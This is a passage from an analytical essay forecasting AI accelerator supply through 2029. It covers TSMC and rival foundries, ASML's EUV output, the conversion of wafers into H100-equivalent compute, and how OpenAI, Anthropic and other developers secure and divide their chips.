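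In the longer term, Musk wants to make a million wafers a month, according to Patel. At 20 passes per wafer, that would take about 400 EUV machines, which is more than exist today and nearly four years of ASML's output at 110 a year. Even if Musk had the money and the buildings, he couldn't reach that scale by 2030 without taking machines from nearly everyone else.

TSMC's possible involvement looks more promising for the near term. If TSMC ran part of the site, its engineers could install a process that already works. But the supply of machines would still limit the gain. TSMC might equip the Terafab building with machines that it would otherwise have put in Arizona or Taiwan.

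### China and older processes

Export controls bar Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so they make 7 nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which must expose a layer several times to print such fine detail. According to Patel, all of China's 7 and 14 nanometre capacity still relies on ASML's DUV machines.

He expects Chinese companies to make DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though he called the question "a shot in the dark". He also expects them to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to get it into mass production. On a similar schedule, Chinese EUV machines wouldn't produce large numbers of chips until the mid-2030s.

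China could still make many more AI chips by 2030, mostly on older processes. Huawei already compensates for weaker dies by putting two in one package. These chips would add to the world's total but would do little for American developers, who are unlikely to buy them. They might also free little capacity at TSMC, since American rules already prevent Chinese companies from ordering its most advanced AI chips.

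Other companies could also go back to 7 nanometre fabs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the interview, pointing out that much of the progress since Nvidia's A100, a 7 nanometre chip, came from better designs and simpler number formats. Dylan Patel replied that the gap between older and newer chips is much wider than their difference in raw speed, because large models run across many chips and lose time whenever data moves between them. For example, he said Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper.

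The example weakens his case, as he partly acknowledged, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process family. Most of that gain must have come from networking and design, and a new 7 nanometre chip could achieve some of it the same way. A stronger objection is that older chips need more electricity for the same work, which is a serious drawback if power becomes scarce around 2028. The N7 lines also aren't idle, because TSMC has begun using them to support N5 and N3.

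### Does it take five years to change foundry?

Wei told analysts in July that there is "no shortcut" for a company that wants to use a new foundry. It has to learn the process, make test chips, work with the foundry and wait for capacity. He estimated that this takes about five years in total.

Wei has an obvious interest in making this claim. He was answering a question about American customers who were talking to Samsung and Intel, and a customer who expects to wait five years elsewhere is more likely to stay with TSMC.

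His five years also seem to include work that some customers can skip. TSMC gives a similar figure, more than five years, for developing a technology and a product, building the capacity and ramping it up. A customer whose foundry already has a working process and spare capacity mainly has to redesign and test its chip.

Past switches between foundries have taken much less than five years from the previous product. Nvidia used Samsung for most of its 2020 gaming GPUs and moved the next generation back to TSMC in 2022. Qualcomm launched a phone processor made by Samsung in late 2021 and a TSMC-made version about six months later. Both companies must have started work well before launch, however, and both already knew the two foundries.

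These examples also support part of Wei's argument. Nvidia and Qualcomm moved from Samsung to TSMC, and the TSMC version of Qualcomm's chip was faster and used less power. A customer can change foundry in two or three years and still end up with a worse chip. It also has to pay for a second design, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the leading edge.

An AI company that starts now could reasonably expect chips in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, if Samsung or Intel has capacity and the process suits large dies. Five years is more plausible if the foundry still has to finish the process or build the fab, so the company would have to wait until about 2031.

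AI companies could also benefit if other customers moved production away from TSMC. Patel says Apple is talking to other manufacturers because AI is squeezing it out of TSMC. If Apple moved some of its simpler chips to Intel or Samsung, TSMC could use the freed capacity for accelerators, and no AI company would have to change its design. These chips are smaller than accelerators, so a high defect rate would ruin a smaller share of them. Apple would still need time to redesign them, and TSMC might have to convert the production lines.

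### How much could the alternatives add?

None of these companies has published how many wafers it will make for AI, so the table gives rough guesses. One phase of a large leading-edge fab typically makes about 25,000 wafers a month. The guesses allow for start dates, other customers and slow increases in production. They also include wafers at TSMC that become available when its other customers leave.

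| Source | Extra wafers a month for AI, end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 10,000–25,000 | 25,000–75,000 |
| Intel | 0–10,000 | 10,000–40,000 |
| Terafab | 0–5,000 | 0–25,000 |
| Total | 10,000–40,000 | 35,000–140,000 |

The total for 2028 is 3–14% of the capacity JPMorgan expects TSMC to add in 2027 and 2028. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, it would supply about 2–9 gigawatts of chips a year, rising to 8–31 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The lower halves of these ranges are more likely, because the conversion assumes every factory gets as many good chips from a wafer as TSMC does.

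Making 140,000 wafers a month would also take nearly 60 EUV machines, about half a year's output for ASML at its 2028 target. If TSMC has empty clean rooms by then and is waiting for machines, it could probably make more good chips with those 60 than its rivals could. The new factories would then add little to the world's supply, or even reduce it, though they would give buyers an alternative to TSMC. They would add their full output to the total only if ASML could equip them without delaying deliveries to TSMC.

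## How much computing power would the planned wafers yield?

TSMC will probably make most of the world's AI wafers through 2029, even if Samsung, Intel and Terafab do well. But the number of wafers is a poor guide to AI compute, because only some of them go to AI and each new generation of accelerators tends to produce more computing power per wafer. In 2025, leading-edge wafer output grew about 1.5-fold, while the computing power of new accelerators grew 2.7-fold.

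### From wafers to computing power

Compute flow, the computing power of the accelerators made in a year, depends on four quantities:

compute flow = leading-edge wafers × share used for accelerators × working accelerators per wafer × computing power per accelerator

Because the quantities are multiplied together, so are their growth factors. If wafer output grows by a factor of 1.2 and AI's share of it grows by a factor of 1.5, compute flow grows by a factor of 1.8, as long as the other two quantities stay the same.

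Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in calculations on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Combining the last two quantities into computing power per wafer is useful because chip designers often trade one for the other. An H100 has one large die and Nvidia's GB200 has two. If a wafer has room for 60 dies, and 70% of dies and 97% of packages work, it yields about 41 H100s or 20 GB200s. Each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but a wafer yields only half as many, so its computing power rises about 1.25 times, from 41 to 51 H100e.

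The actual gain can be calculated from estimates for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e and estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100e were new. The wafer figures come from Epoch AI's model of chip components.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
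|---|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers worldwide | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5 times |
| Share used for accelerators | 7.1% | About 10% | 1.4 times |
| Wafers used for accelerators | 177,000 | 383,000 | 2.2 times |
| New computing power | 5 million H100e | 13 million H100e | 2.7 times |
| Computing power per wafer | 28 H100e | 35 H100e | 1.25 times |

More wafers for AI therefore explain most of the growth in 2025. The split between the first two rows is uncertain because it depends on an estimated wafer price. An error in that price wouldn't change the 2.2, because if Epoch AI has overestimated total output, it has also underestimated the share by an offsetting amount.

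The gain of 1.25 is probably a little too low. Nvidia used wafers for about 700,000 H200s that it still had in stock at the end of 2025, and for 600,000–700,000 H20s that it couldn't sell because of export controls. At 41 chips per wafer, these chips took about 33,000 wafers, some of them from 2024. Leaving these wafers out raises the gain to roughly 1.3–1.35.

### Where the gain per wafer comes from

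Better manufacturing processes provide a modest part of the gain. TSMC advertises N2 as 10–15% faster than N3E, the main version of N3, at the same power, with about 15% more circuitry in the same area. Together these would raise computing power per wafer by about 30%. The move from N5 to N3 gave a larger gain, perhaps 50%. But AI companies change process only every three or four years, so the average gain is about 10% a year. New processes also tend to start with lower yields, which delays some of the benefit.

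Chip design can add more. The GB200 does 1.25 times as much computation per die as the H100, using the same process family. Nvidia rates Rubin, which moves to the N3 process, at about 17.5 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is a million billion calculations a second) on 8-bit numbers, compared with 5 for the GB200 and 2 for the H100. Rubin and the GB200 both have two large compute dies, and the new process explains less than half of the 3.5-fold difference between them. Most of the rest probably comes from giving more of the chip to arithmetic, using more power, and moving the input and output circuits to separate dies.

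Those separate dies also need silicon, as do the faster CPUs and network chips around each Rubin, so the gain per wafer is smaller than 3.5 times. Chiam and colleagues estimate what a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers could produce, and their figures work out to about 56 H100e per wafer for Rubin and 32 for TPU v7. The average for all accelerators in 2025 was 35, so a complete switch to Rubin would raise computing power per wafer at least 1.6 times. This is a minimum because the Rubin figure probably includes supporting chips that the 2025 average leaves out. If the switch takes two years, computing power per wafer would grow at least 1.27 times a year. Buyers of Google's TPUs would gain nothing from TPU v7 on this measure, though its successors should do better.

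Lower-precision number formats can produce the largest jumps in a chip's quoted peak speed. They use fewer bits for each number, so the arithmetic circuits can be smaller and the chip has less data to move. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. To remove this effect, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits used for each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long then shows no improvement.

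According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s can do 720 PFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and a rack of GB300s can do 1,080. Both chips use the N5 family of processes, so the 50% increase needed no new process. Nvidia's specifications show no increase at 8 bits, though, so the GB300 may help a company that serves a model in 4-bit numbers but doesn't raise peak speed for one that trains in 8-bit numbers.

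Improvements in the manufacturing process and general chip design help with both training and inference (running a finished model). So does the 8-bit format, which Epoch AI understands the major laboratories now use for training. Training in 4 bits is harder because training adjusts a model through a huge number of tiny changes, which coarse rounding can erase. Developers therefore keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

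Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widely used. Nvidia introduced 4-bit arithmetic with Blackwell, which began shipping in late 2024, so 4-bit training might become common around 2028. That could give training a one-off boost of up to two times, which H100e doesn't count. A doubling over three years equals growth of about 26% a year. The boost would be hard to repeat because there is little precision left to give up below 4 bits.

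H100e also understates how much inference has gained, because chips often wait for data while a model writes its answer. They have to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. Faster memory and faster links between chips can therefore increase output even if peak computing speed stays the same. In November Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Much of this gain doesn't carry over to training, which spends more of its time on arithmetic.

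### When AI's share can't rise any further

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose wafer output grows 1.3 times a year, AI's share of it 1.3 times and computing power per wafer 1.35 times:

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.35 = 2.28

Compute flow then grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year, doubling every ten months. Each of the three factors accounts for about a third of the growth.

AI's share is the only one with a fixed upper limit. If it starts at 30%, growth of 1.3 times a year takes it to 39%, 51% and 66% within three years, and it would pass 100% in the fifth. Long before then, AI companies would have to take wafers from phone and PC makers that are willing to pay a lot to keep them. Once the share stops rising, only two factors remain:

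1.3 × 1.35 = 1.76

In this example, compute flow now takes about 15 months to double, even though no factory has closed or missed its schedule and TSMC is still adding wafers as fast as before. This slow-growth version of the chip ceiling could occur while TSMC reports record output every quarter.

Growth in AI chip production has depended heavily on taking a larger share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. That is about 1.8-fold growth a year, well above any rate TSMC plans for its leading-edge capacity as a whole.

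### Low, central and high cases to 2029

The cases below start from a compute flow of 33 million H100e in 2026, which assumes that flow grew 2.5 times from 2025. They apply these growth factors to the next three years:

| Yearly growth | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| AI's share in 2027 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
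| AI's share in 2028 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| AI's share in 2029 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The range for wafers comes from different readings of TSMC's plans. Tom's Hardware estimates that N2 capacity will reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC's combined capacity for N2, N3 and N5 would then be roughly 500,000 a month. JPMorgan forecasts another 117,000 in 2027, which would be a 23% increase. TSMC's growth rates from April (70% a year for N2, 25% for N3 and N5 together) imply an increase of about 33%. If N2 capacity instead doubles in 2027, in line with TSMC's October forecast, the increase is nearly 40%.

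For computing power per wafer, the low case is slightly below the gain measured in 2025. The central case is near the top of the corrected estimate for that year and allows for Rubin. The high case is close to a longer trend in the largest AI supercomputers. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports an Epoch AI study's finding that these systems' performance grew 2.5 times a year and their number of chips 1.6 times, so performance per chip grew nearly 1.6 times. Chips also contained more silicon over time, so 1.5 times per wafer would be a very good result. The real gains will be uneven and probably largest in 2027, as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

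AI's share of leading-edge wafers is the most speculative factor. Its share of N3 is expected to jump from just under 60% to 86%, and the high case for 2027 applies that jump to the whole leading edge. The central case assumes a smaller increase because AI won't gain as much on N5 and N2. Overall, AI's share rises from about 30% in 2026 to 33% in the low case, 40% in the central case and 55% in the high case in 2027.

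| Growth of compute flow | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 2028 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 2029 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Flow in 2029 | 108 million H100e | 235 million H100e | 565 million H100e |

These cases assume that packaging and memory keep up, which is doubtful in the high case because AI's wafer supply would have to nearly double in 2027 (1.4 × 1.4). TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by an average of 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, but analysts' benchmarks suggest growth of only about 40% in 2026. Even the central case requires 56% more AI wafers in 2027, so TSMC's packaging growth would have to speed up again or other companies would have to do more of the packaging.

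Funding could also run short. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues and chips remain a constant share of total costs, the central case requires AI investment in 2029 to be about 3.2 times its 2026 level. Epoch AI expected investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. The central case would need more than $3 trillion a year in 2029, and the high case nearly $8 trillion. I doubt investment will reach the high-case figure unless AI has already made the world economy grow much faster. Lower chip prices would reduce these amounts, and Nvidia has room to cut its prices if supply catches up with demand.

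The central case also needs a lot of electricity. According to Patel's figures, which Kandek (2026) summarizes, a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 61,000 logic wafers. If all of AI's roughly 1.3 million wafers in 2026 went into such systems, they would be enough for about 21 gigawatts. By 2029, AI's supply in the central case would be enough for about 62 gigawatts a year. ASML's machines could probably support that, but companies would have to connect new data centres about three times as fast as in 2026.

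### What happens to the stock

AI developers can use accelerators from earlier years as well as new ones, so the stock of computing power responds slowly to changes in output. In the earlier example, yearly output rises from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8 and then stays at 8, but the stock keeps growing, from 15 units to 23 and then 31.

Retirements eventually stop this growth. If every chip lasts exactly four years, the stock goes from 15 to 22, 28 and 32 units and stays there, because each year's 8 new units only replace the 8 that wear out. With constant output, the stock cannot exceed one year's output multiplied by the life of a chip.

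Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia AI chips typically last three to six years. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates, but this makes little difference while sales grow quickly. Based on the figures above, over 90% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old. Old chips have kept their value in the shortage, with rents for Hopper GPUs rising. An electricity shortage could lead owners to retire old chips sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

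The table gives the stock in each case before retirements, with its growth over the previous year in brackets.

| Stock at end of year, million H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 105 (2.0 times) | 122 (2.3 times) | 150 (2.8 times) |
| 2028 | 181 (1.7 times) | 257 (2.1 times) | 395 (2.6 times) |
| 2029 | 289 (1.6 times) | 492 (1.9 times) | 959 (2.4 times) |

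If chips lasted only three years, all chips sold through 2026 would be retired by the end of 2029. That would remove 53 million H100e from each total, or 18% of the stock in the low case, 11% in the central case and 6% in the high case. Retirements take a larger share of the stock when supply grows slowly, so they would make a slowdown somewhat worse.

Not all of this stock would be running. Epoch AI estimates that if installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. A six-month delay would reduce that to 12 million. A constant delay lowers the compute in use without changing its long-run growth rate, but a lengthening delay would temporarily slow growth.

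### Which recent growth rates can continue?

Epoch AI's estimates of growth in AI compute fell during 2026. In January, its *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch used 3.4 times a year in May, but by November its estimate for the latest year was 2.6 times.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that supply slowed sharply in 2026, because the earlier rates include the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions of compute grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI estimated in October that these additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. When additions grow at a steady rate, total compute gradually comes to grow at that rate too, so one would expect its annual growth to fall towards a factor of 2.5 as the effect of the surge fades.

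The flow of new computing power may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July. Some of the wafers that TSMC made for Rubin in 2026 will count as computing power in 2027, so growth could rise again for a while. A new chip can change the figures quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled because more of them were newer models.

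The planned wafers probably can't sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power through 2029. With wafer output growing 1.3 times a year and AI's share flat, computing power per wafer would have to grow 1.9 times a year. Rubin might achieve that for one year, but there is no evidence since Hopper that chip designers can do it three years in a row. For total computing power to grow 3.3 times a year, computing power per wafer would have to grow 2.5 times a year, which seems out of reach.

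A stock that roughly doubles each year is much more plausible. In the central case it does so through 2029, helped at first by AI's rising share of wafers. In the low case it doubles only in 2027, and by 2029 its annual growth has slowed to a factor of 1.6.

If flow kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach 516 million H100e in 2029, more than twice the central case. That trend would have passed the central case's 2029 level only about ten months earlier, and the low case's level about 20 months earlier. These delays would lengthen after 2029, because flow in both cases would still be growing more slowly than the trend.

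## Does a limit on all AI chips limit the largest developers?

A limit on total supply wouldn't stop the largest developers from growing quickly for the first few years. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI estimates that after that growth OpenAI still used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute, so it could keep growing faster than the total by taking a larger share. A developer can also train bigger models without extra chips, by moving some from serving users to training or by training for longer, but none of these three methods works indefinitely.

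### How long a growing share can last

The following example is illustrative. A developer starts with 10% of the world's compute stock. Its own compute grows 3.4 times a year and the world's grows 2.3 times, so its share is multiplied by about 1.48 each year:

share after t years = 10% × (3.4 ÷ 2.3)^t

| Year | Share of world stock | Share of that year's new compute it must obtain |
|---|---|---|
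| Start | 10% | |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 2 | 22% | 27% |
| 3 | 32% | 40% |
| 4 | 48% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 104% | 130% |

The developer holds about a third of the stock after three years and nearly half after four. The limit appears sooner in the last column, because the developer must get most of its extra compute from new chips. By the sixth year it would need more new chips than the world produces. Its compute could then grow at most 2.3 times a year, the world's rate.

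Competition or slower supply growth would bring the limit forward. Two such developers would together need 119% of new compute in the fourth year, so they couldn't both sustain their growth. If the world's stock of compute grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year, a single developer would hold more than half of it within three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seem to be on a path like this. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel estimated that the two companies would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. He measures compute in gigawatts of power and expects the world to add 30 in 2026. To take 30% of that, each company would have to finish the year with about 6 gigawatts. Patel was sure only that each would pass 5, and if they only just did, their combined share would be closer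 to 22%.

Patel was less confident about 2028. To reach 100 gigawatts between them, the two companies would have to buy 70–80% of that year's new compute. He thought this would push prices up sharply, and wasn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much. A developer's share of new compute could therefore stop rising well before 100%.

### Who has booked the wafers

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used chips that other companies booked TSMC capacity to make. Neither TSMC nor its customers publish how many wafers each customer has reserved. Estimates are rough, and those for Nvidia and Apple differ in quality.

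Nvidia's share of N3 output in 2026 is probably under half. Chiam and colleagues expected all AI-related chips to take just under 60% of that output, and Google, Amazon and AMD also use N3. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter. At about 14 TPUs per wafer, the yield implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures, those chips needed some 58,000 wafers, or up to 15% of N3 output. Nvidia's share could become a majority in 2027, when AI's total is due to reach 86%. This estimate depends on a commercial research firm's model, and some of the TPUs may have been older chips made on N5.

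Trade-press reports in 2025 put Apple's share of TSMC's early N2 capacity at about half. They relied on unnamed supply-chain sources, so they are no more trustworthy than the reports that N2 is sold out. The claim is plausible, since Apple has often been the first large customer for a new TSMC process, but it is hard to check because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't separate Apple's wafers from those of other companies outside AI. Apple's share of early capacity is also weak evidence of its share in 2028, by which time TSMC plans to have several times as much N2 capacity.

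Apple's N2 booking matters less to AI developers than Nvidia's N3 booking, because most accelerators are moving to N3. AMD is a partial exception. Its MI400 series uses N2 for the main compute dies and N3 for the supporting dies, so AMD competes with Apple for N2 wafers.

### From the foundry to the developer

AI chips usually pass through two companies between the factory and the developer. A chip designer such as Nvidia reserves the wafers, memory and packaging, then sells the finished accelerators to a cloud company, which installs them and rents them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

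TSMC divides its wafers among chip designers, the designers divide accelerators among cloud companies, and the cloud companies divide computing time among AI developers and their own products. Google, for instance, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shared the rest with search, advertising and other internal uses. DeepMind may therefore have had less compute than OpenAI, even though Google owned more than any other company.

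Anthropic's purchase of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems involves even more companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains the arrangement:

- Investors have committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the deal.
- That company buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Broadcom covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
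- Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, leases buildings at five sites to house Anthropic's systems, and Google provides similar support for the rent.

Anthropic can therefore get a very large number of chips without booking wafers or paying for the racks upfront, but only if Google and Broadcom have reserved enough capacity at TSMC.

### What the developers have committed to

The compute figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with 90% ranges in brackets. They cover the compute each developer used, whether it owned or rented the chips.

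| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, million H100e | Commitments and plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | About $50 billion of compute spending in 2026; "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | No separate figure; Google also rents from SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | $895 billion in data-centre commitments to 2045 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Meta's Hyperion site, expected to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028; cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
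| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100e the largest known AI data centre |

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e. That was 38% of the compute running at the time if new chips take three months to install, or about half if they take six. With a share that large, they can't all expand for long by taking chips from the rest of the world.

The commitments in the last column aren't comparable. OpenAI's $50 billion is one year's spending, about three times what it spent in 2025. Hyperion is a building project whose chips will also run Meta's advertising and recommendation systems. Anthropic's $895 billion covers nearly two decades. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarizes a Fortune article, doesn't specify how much of that falls before 2030.

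An earlier total for Anthropic is more informative because Reuters reported what was in it. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the Reuters report, Anthropic's confidential share prospectus listed:

- $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to Broadcom
- $111.1 billion to Google
- $110 billion to Amazon
- $31.4 billion to Microsoft
- up to $84.5 billion to xAI
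- more than $20 billion of computing capacity from AMD

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. This matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancelable or payable whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google and Amazon, it must pay them the difference. By contrast, Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Anthropic can largely cancel the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

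These contracts are firmer than most of the reported wafer bookings for 2028 and beyond. They give chip designers a reason to reserve more capacity, but they don't guarantee that TSMC will have it. Anthropic's prospectus lists shortages of chips and data-centre equipment among the company's risks.

### Moving chips from users to training

Developers use their chips to serve customers, run research experiments and train the models they release. Moving chips into training can raise training compute even when the total number of chips is fixed. How much this could add depends on the current split, for which there are a few estimates.

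| Estimate | Serving users | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | At most 44% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | At most 27% | At least 66% |
| Leading developers, 2026 (Patel) | 40% | 60%: 50% experiments, 10% training the models themselves |

The Anthropic figures, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), are the best documented. They are shares of spending, based on published accounts but partly estimated. Neither column includes free use of Claude, which accounted for up to 7% in 2026, and the research column includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models. There are no comparable figures for Google, Meta or xAI.

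If Anthropic moved every chip to research and training, it would have about 1.5 times as much compute for that work as in early 2026. It could do this only once, and it would lose its income. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. At that rate, moving another tenth of its compute away from customers would have reduced its revenue by about $6 billion over the six months.

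Patel nevertheless expects developers to give customers a smaller share of their compute over time. As each chip earns more, a developer can cover its costs with fewer chips and use the rest to build better models. Anthropic's figures fit this so far. But holding chips back from customers may be harder to defend once Anthropic and OpenAI have public shareholders, who could see how much revenue each company was giving up.

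Developers have more room to shift compute within research and training, because final training runs use so little of the total. Patel says Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos, one of its largest models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. An internal memo from OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, so the run used at most about a seventh of that capacity. Both figures come from outside Anthropic.

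Anthropic could in principle have made that run seven times as large without any more chips, but it would have had to stop its experiments and turn off Claude. Its chips were also spread over many sites, and Patel says it is hard to coordinate one training run across them. Using a third or half of its chips seems more realistic, and would still have made the run two to three and a half times as large.

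### Longer runs and the growth of training compute

Training for longer is the simplest way to use more compute. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer can often get a better model by starting later. If that trend in length continued, runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

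Patel's two-month figure for Mythos suggests there may be more room than this, because a run of that length could become four and a half times as long before reaching the limit. However, his figure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year, more and better chips must account for a factor of about 3.6. The world's stock of compute has not grown that fast at any time since 2022, so the largest runs have been taking a growing share of it.

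The estimate is less current than its date suggests, because developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure is still xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel's description of Mythos allows a rough calculation for a later model. If the chips that trained it were like OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 200 megawatts would have powered about 180,000 H100e. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed for 60 days, they would have done about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 times Grok 4's compute. Patel implies that Anthropic trained the model by February 2026, when the 5-fold trend would have given about 2.5 times Grok 4's compute. But the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

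Suppose a developer's share of world compute stopped rising and its runs couldn't get any longer. In the earlier example, its fleet would then grow 2.3-fold a year. To keep its largest run growing 5-fold a year, the developer would have to multiply that run's share of the fleet by about 2.2 each year. Starting from a seventh, the run's share would reach 31% after one year and 67% after two. The developer could therefore sustain the 5-fold trend for a year or two after its share of world compute stopped rising, but each year it would have less of its fleet left for customers and experiments.

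### Does early booking shut out late buyers?

Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has told investors that buying compute early gave it a large advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic had been more cautious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk. Then demand for Claude surged. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues wrote that a shortage of compute kept it from adding more.

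Anthropic's statements support the view that it matters when a developer buys compute. The company links its high revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It also says customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. By buying cautiously, it avoided paying for chips it might not need, but it had to turn away business.

Anthropic's caution didn't keep it short of supply for long. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. It confirmed to Techopedia that it would pay nearly $1.25 billion a month. By October its agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Its total spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI finds that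 this spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year, compared with 3 for OpenAI.

Developers that bought compute late paid more for it. Patel puts the usual price at $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and says SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million. Anthropic could afford this because, he estimates, it was earning as much as $50 million from each megawatt. Google's purchase also suggests that booking early gives only limited protection, since Google designs its own chips and owns more AI compute than anyone else but still had to pay a late buyer's price.

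Renting from SpaceX didn't add to the world's supply, because Anthropic got chips that xAI would otherwise have used or rented to someone else. Using other chip families gave Anthropic access to factory capacity booked by other companies. Google and Broadcom reserved the capacity for TPUs, though TPUs compete with Nvidia's Rubin for N3 wafers. Forkast reports that Anthropic will also get 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 from the first half of 2027, and these chips should be made partly on N2 wafers instead. Anthropic had to build software that spreads its work across four kinds of accelerator, which a smaller company might struggle to do.

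xAI is a different kind of latecomer. Musk founded it in 2023, well after OpenAI and Google had secured large supplies, and it now has the largest known AI data centre. It bought many of its chips before the shortage of N3 wafers, however, and had unusually rich backers. Its decision to rent out so much of its capacity also suggests that it is harder to make good use of chips than to buy them.

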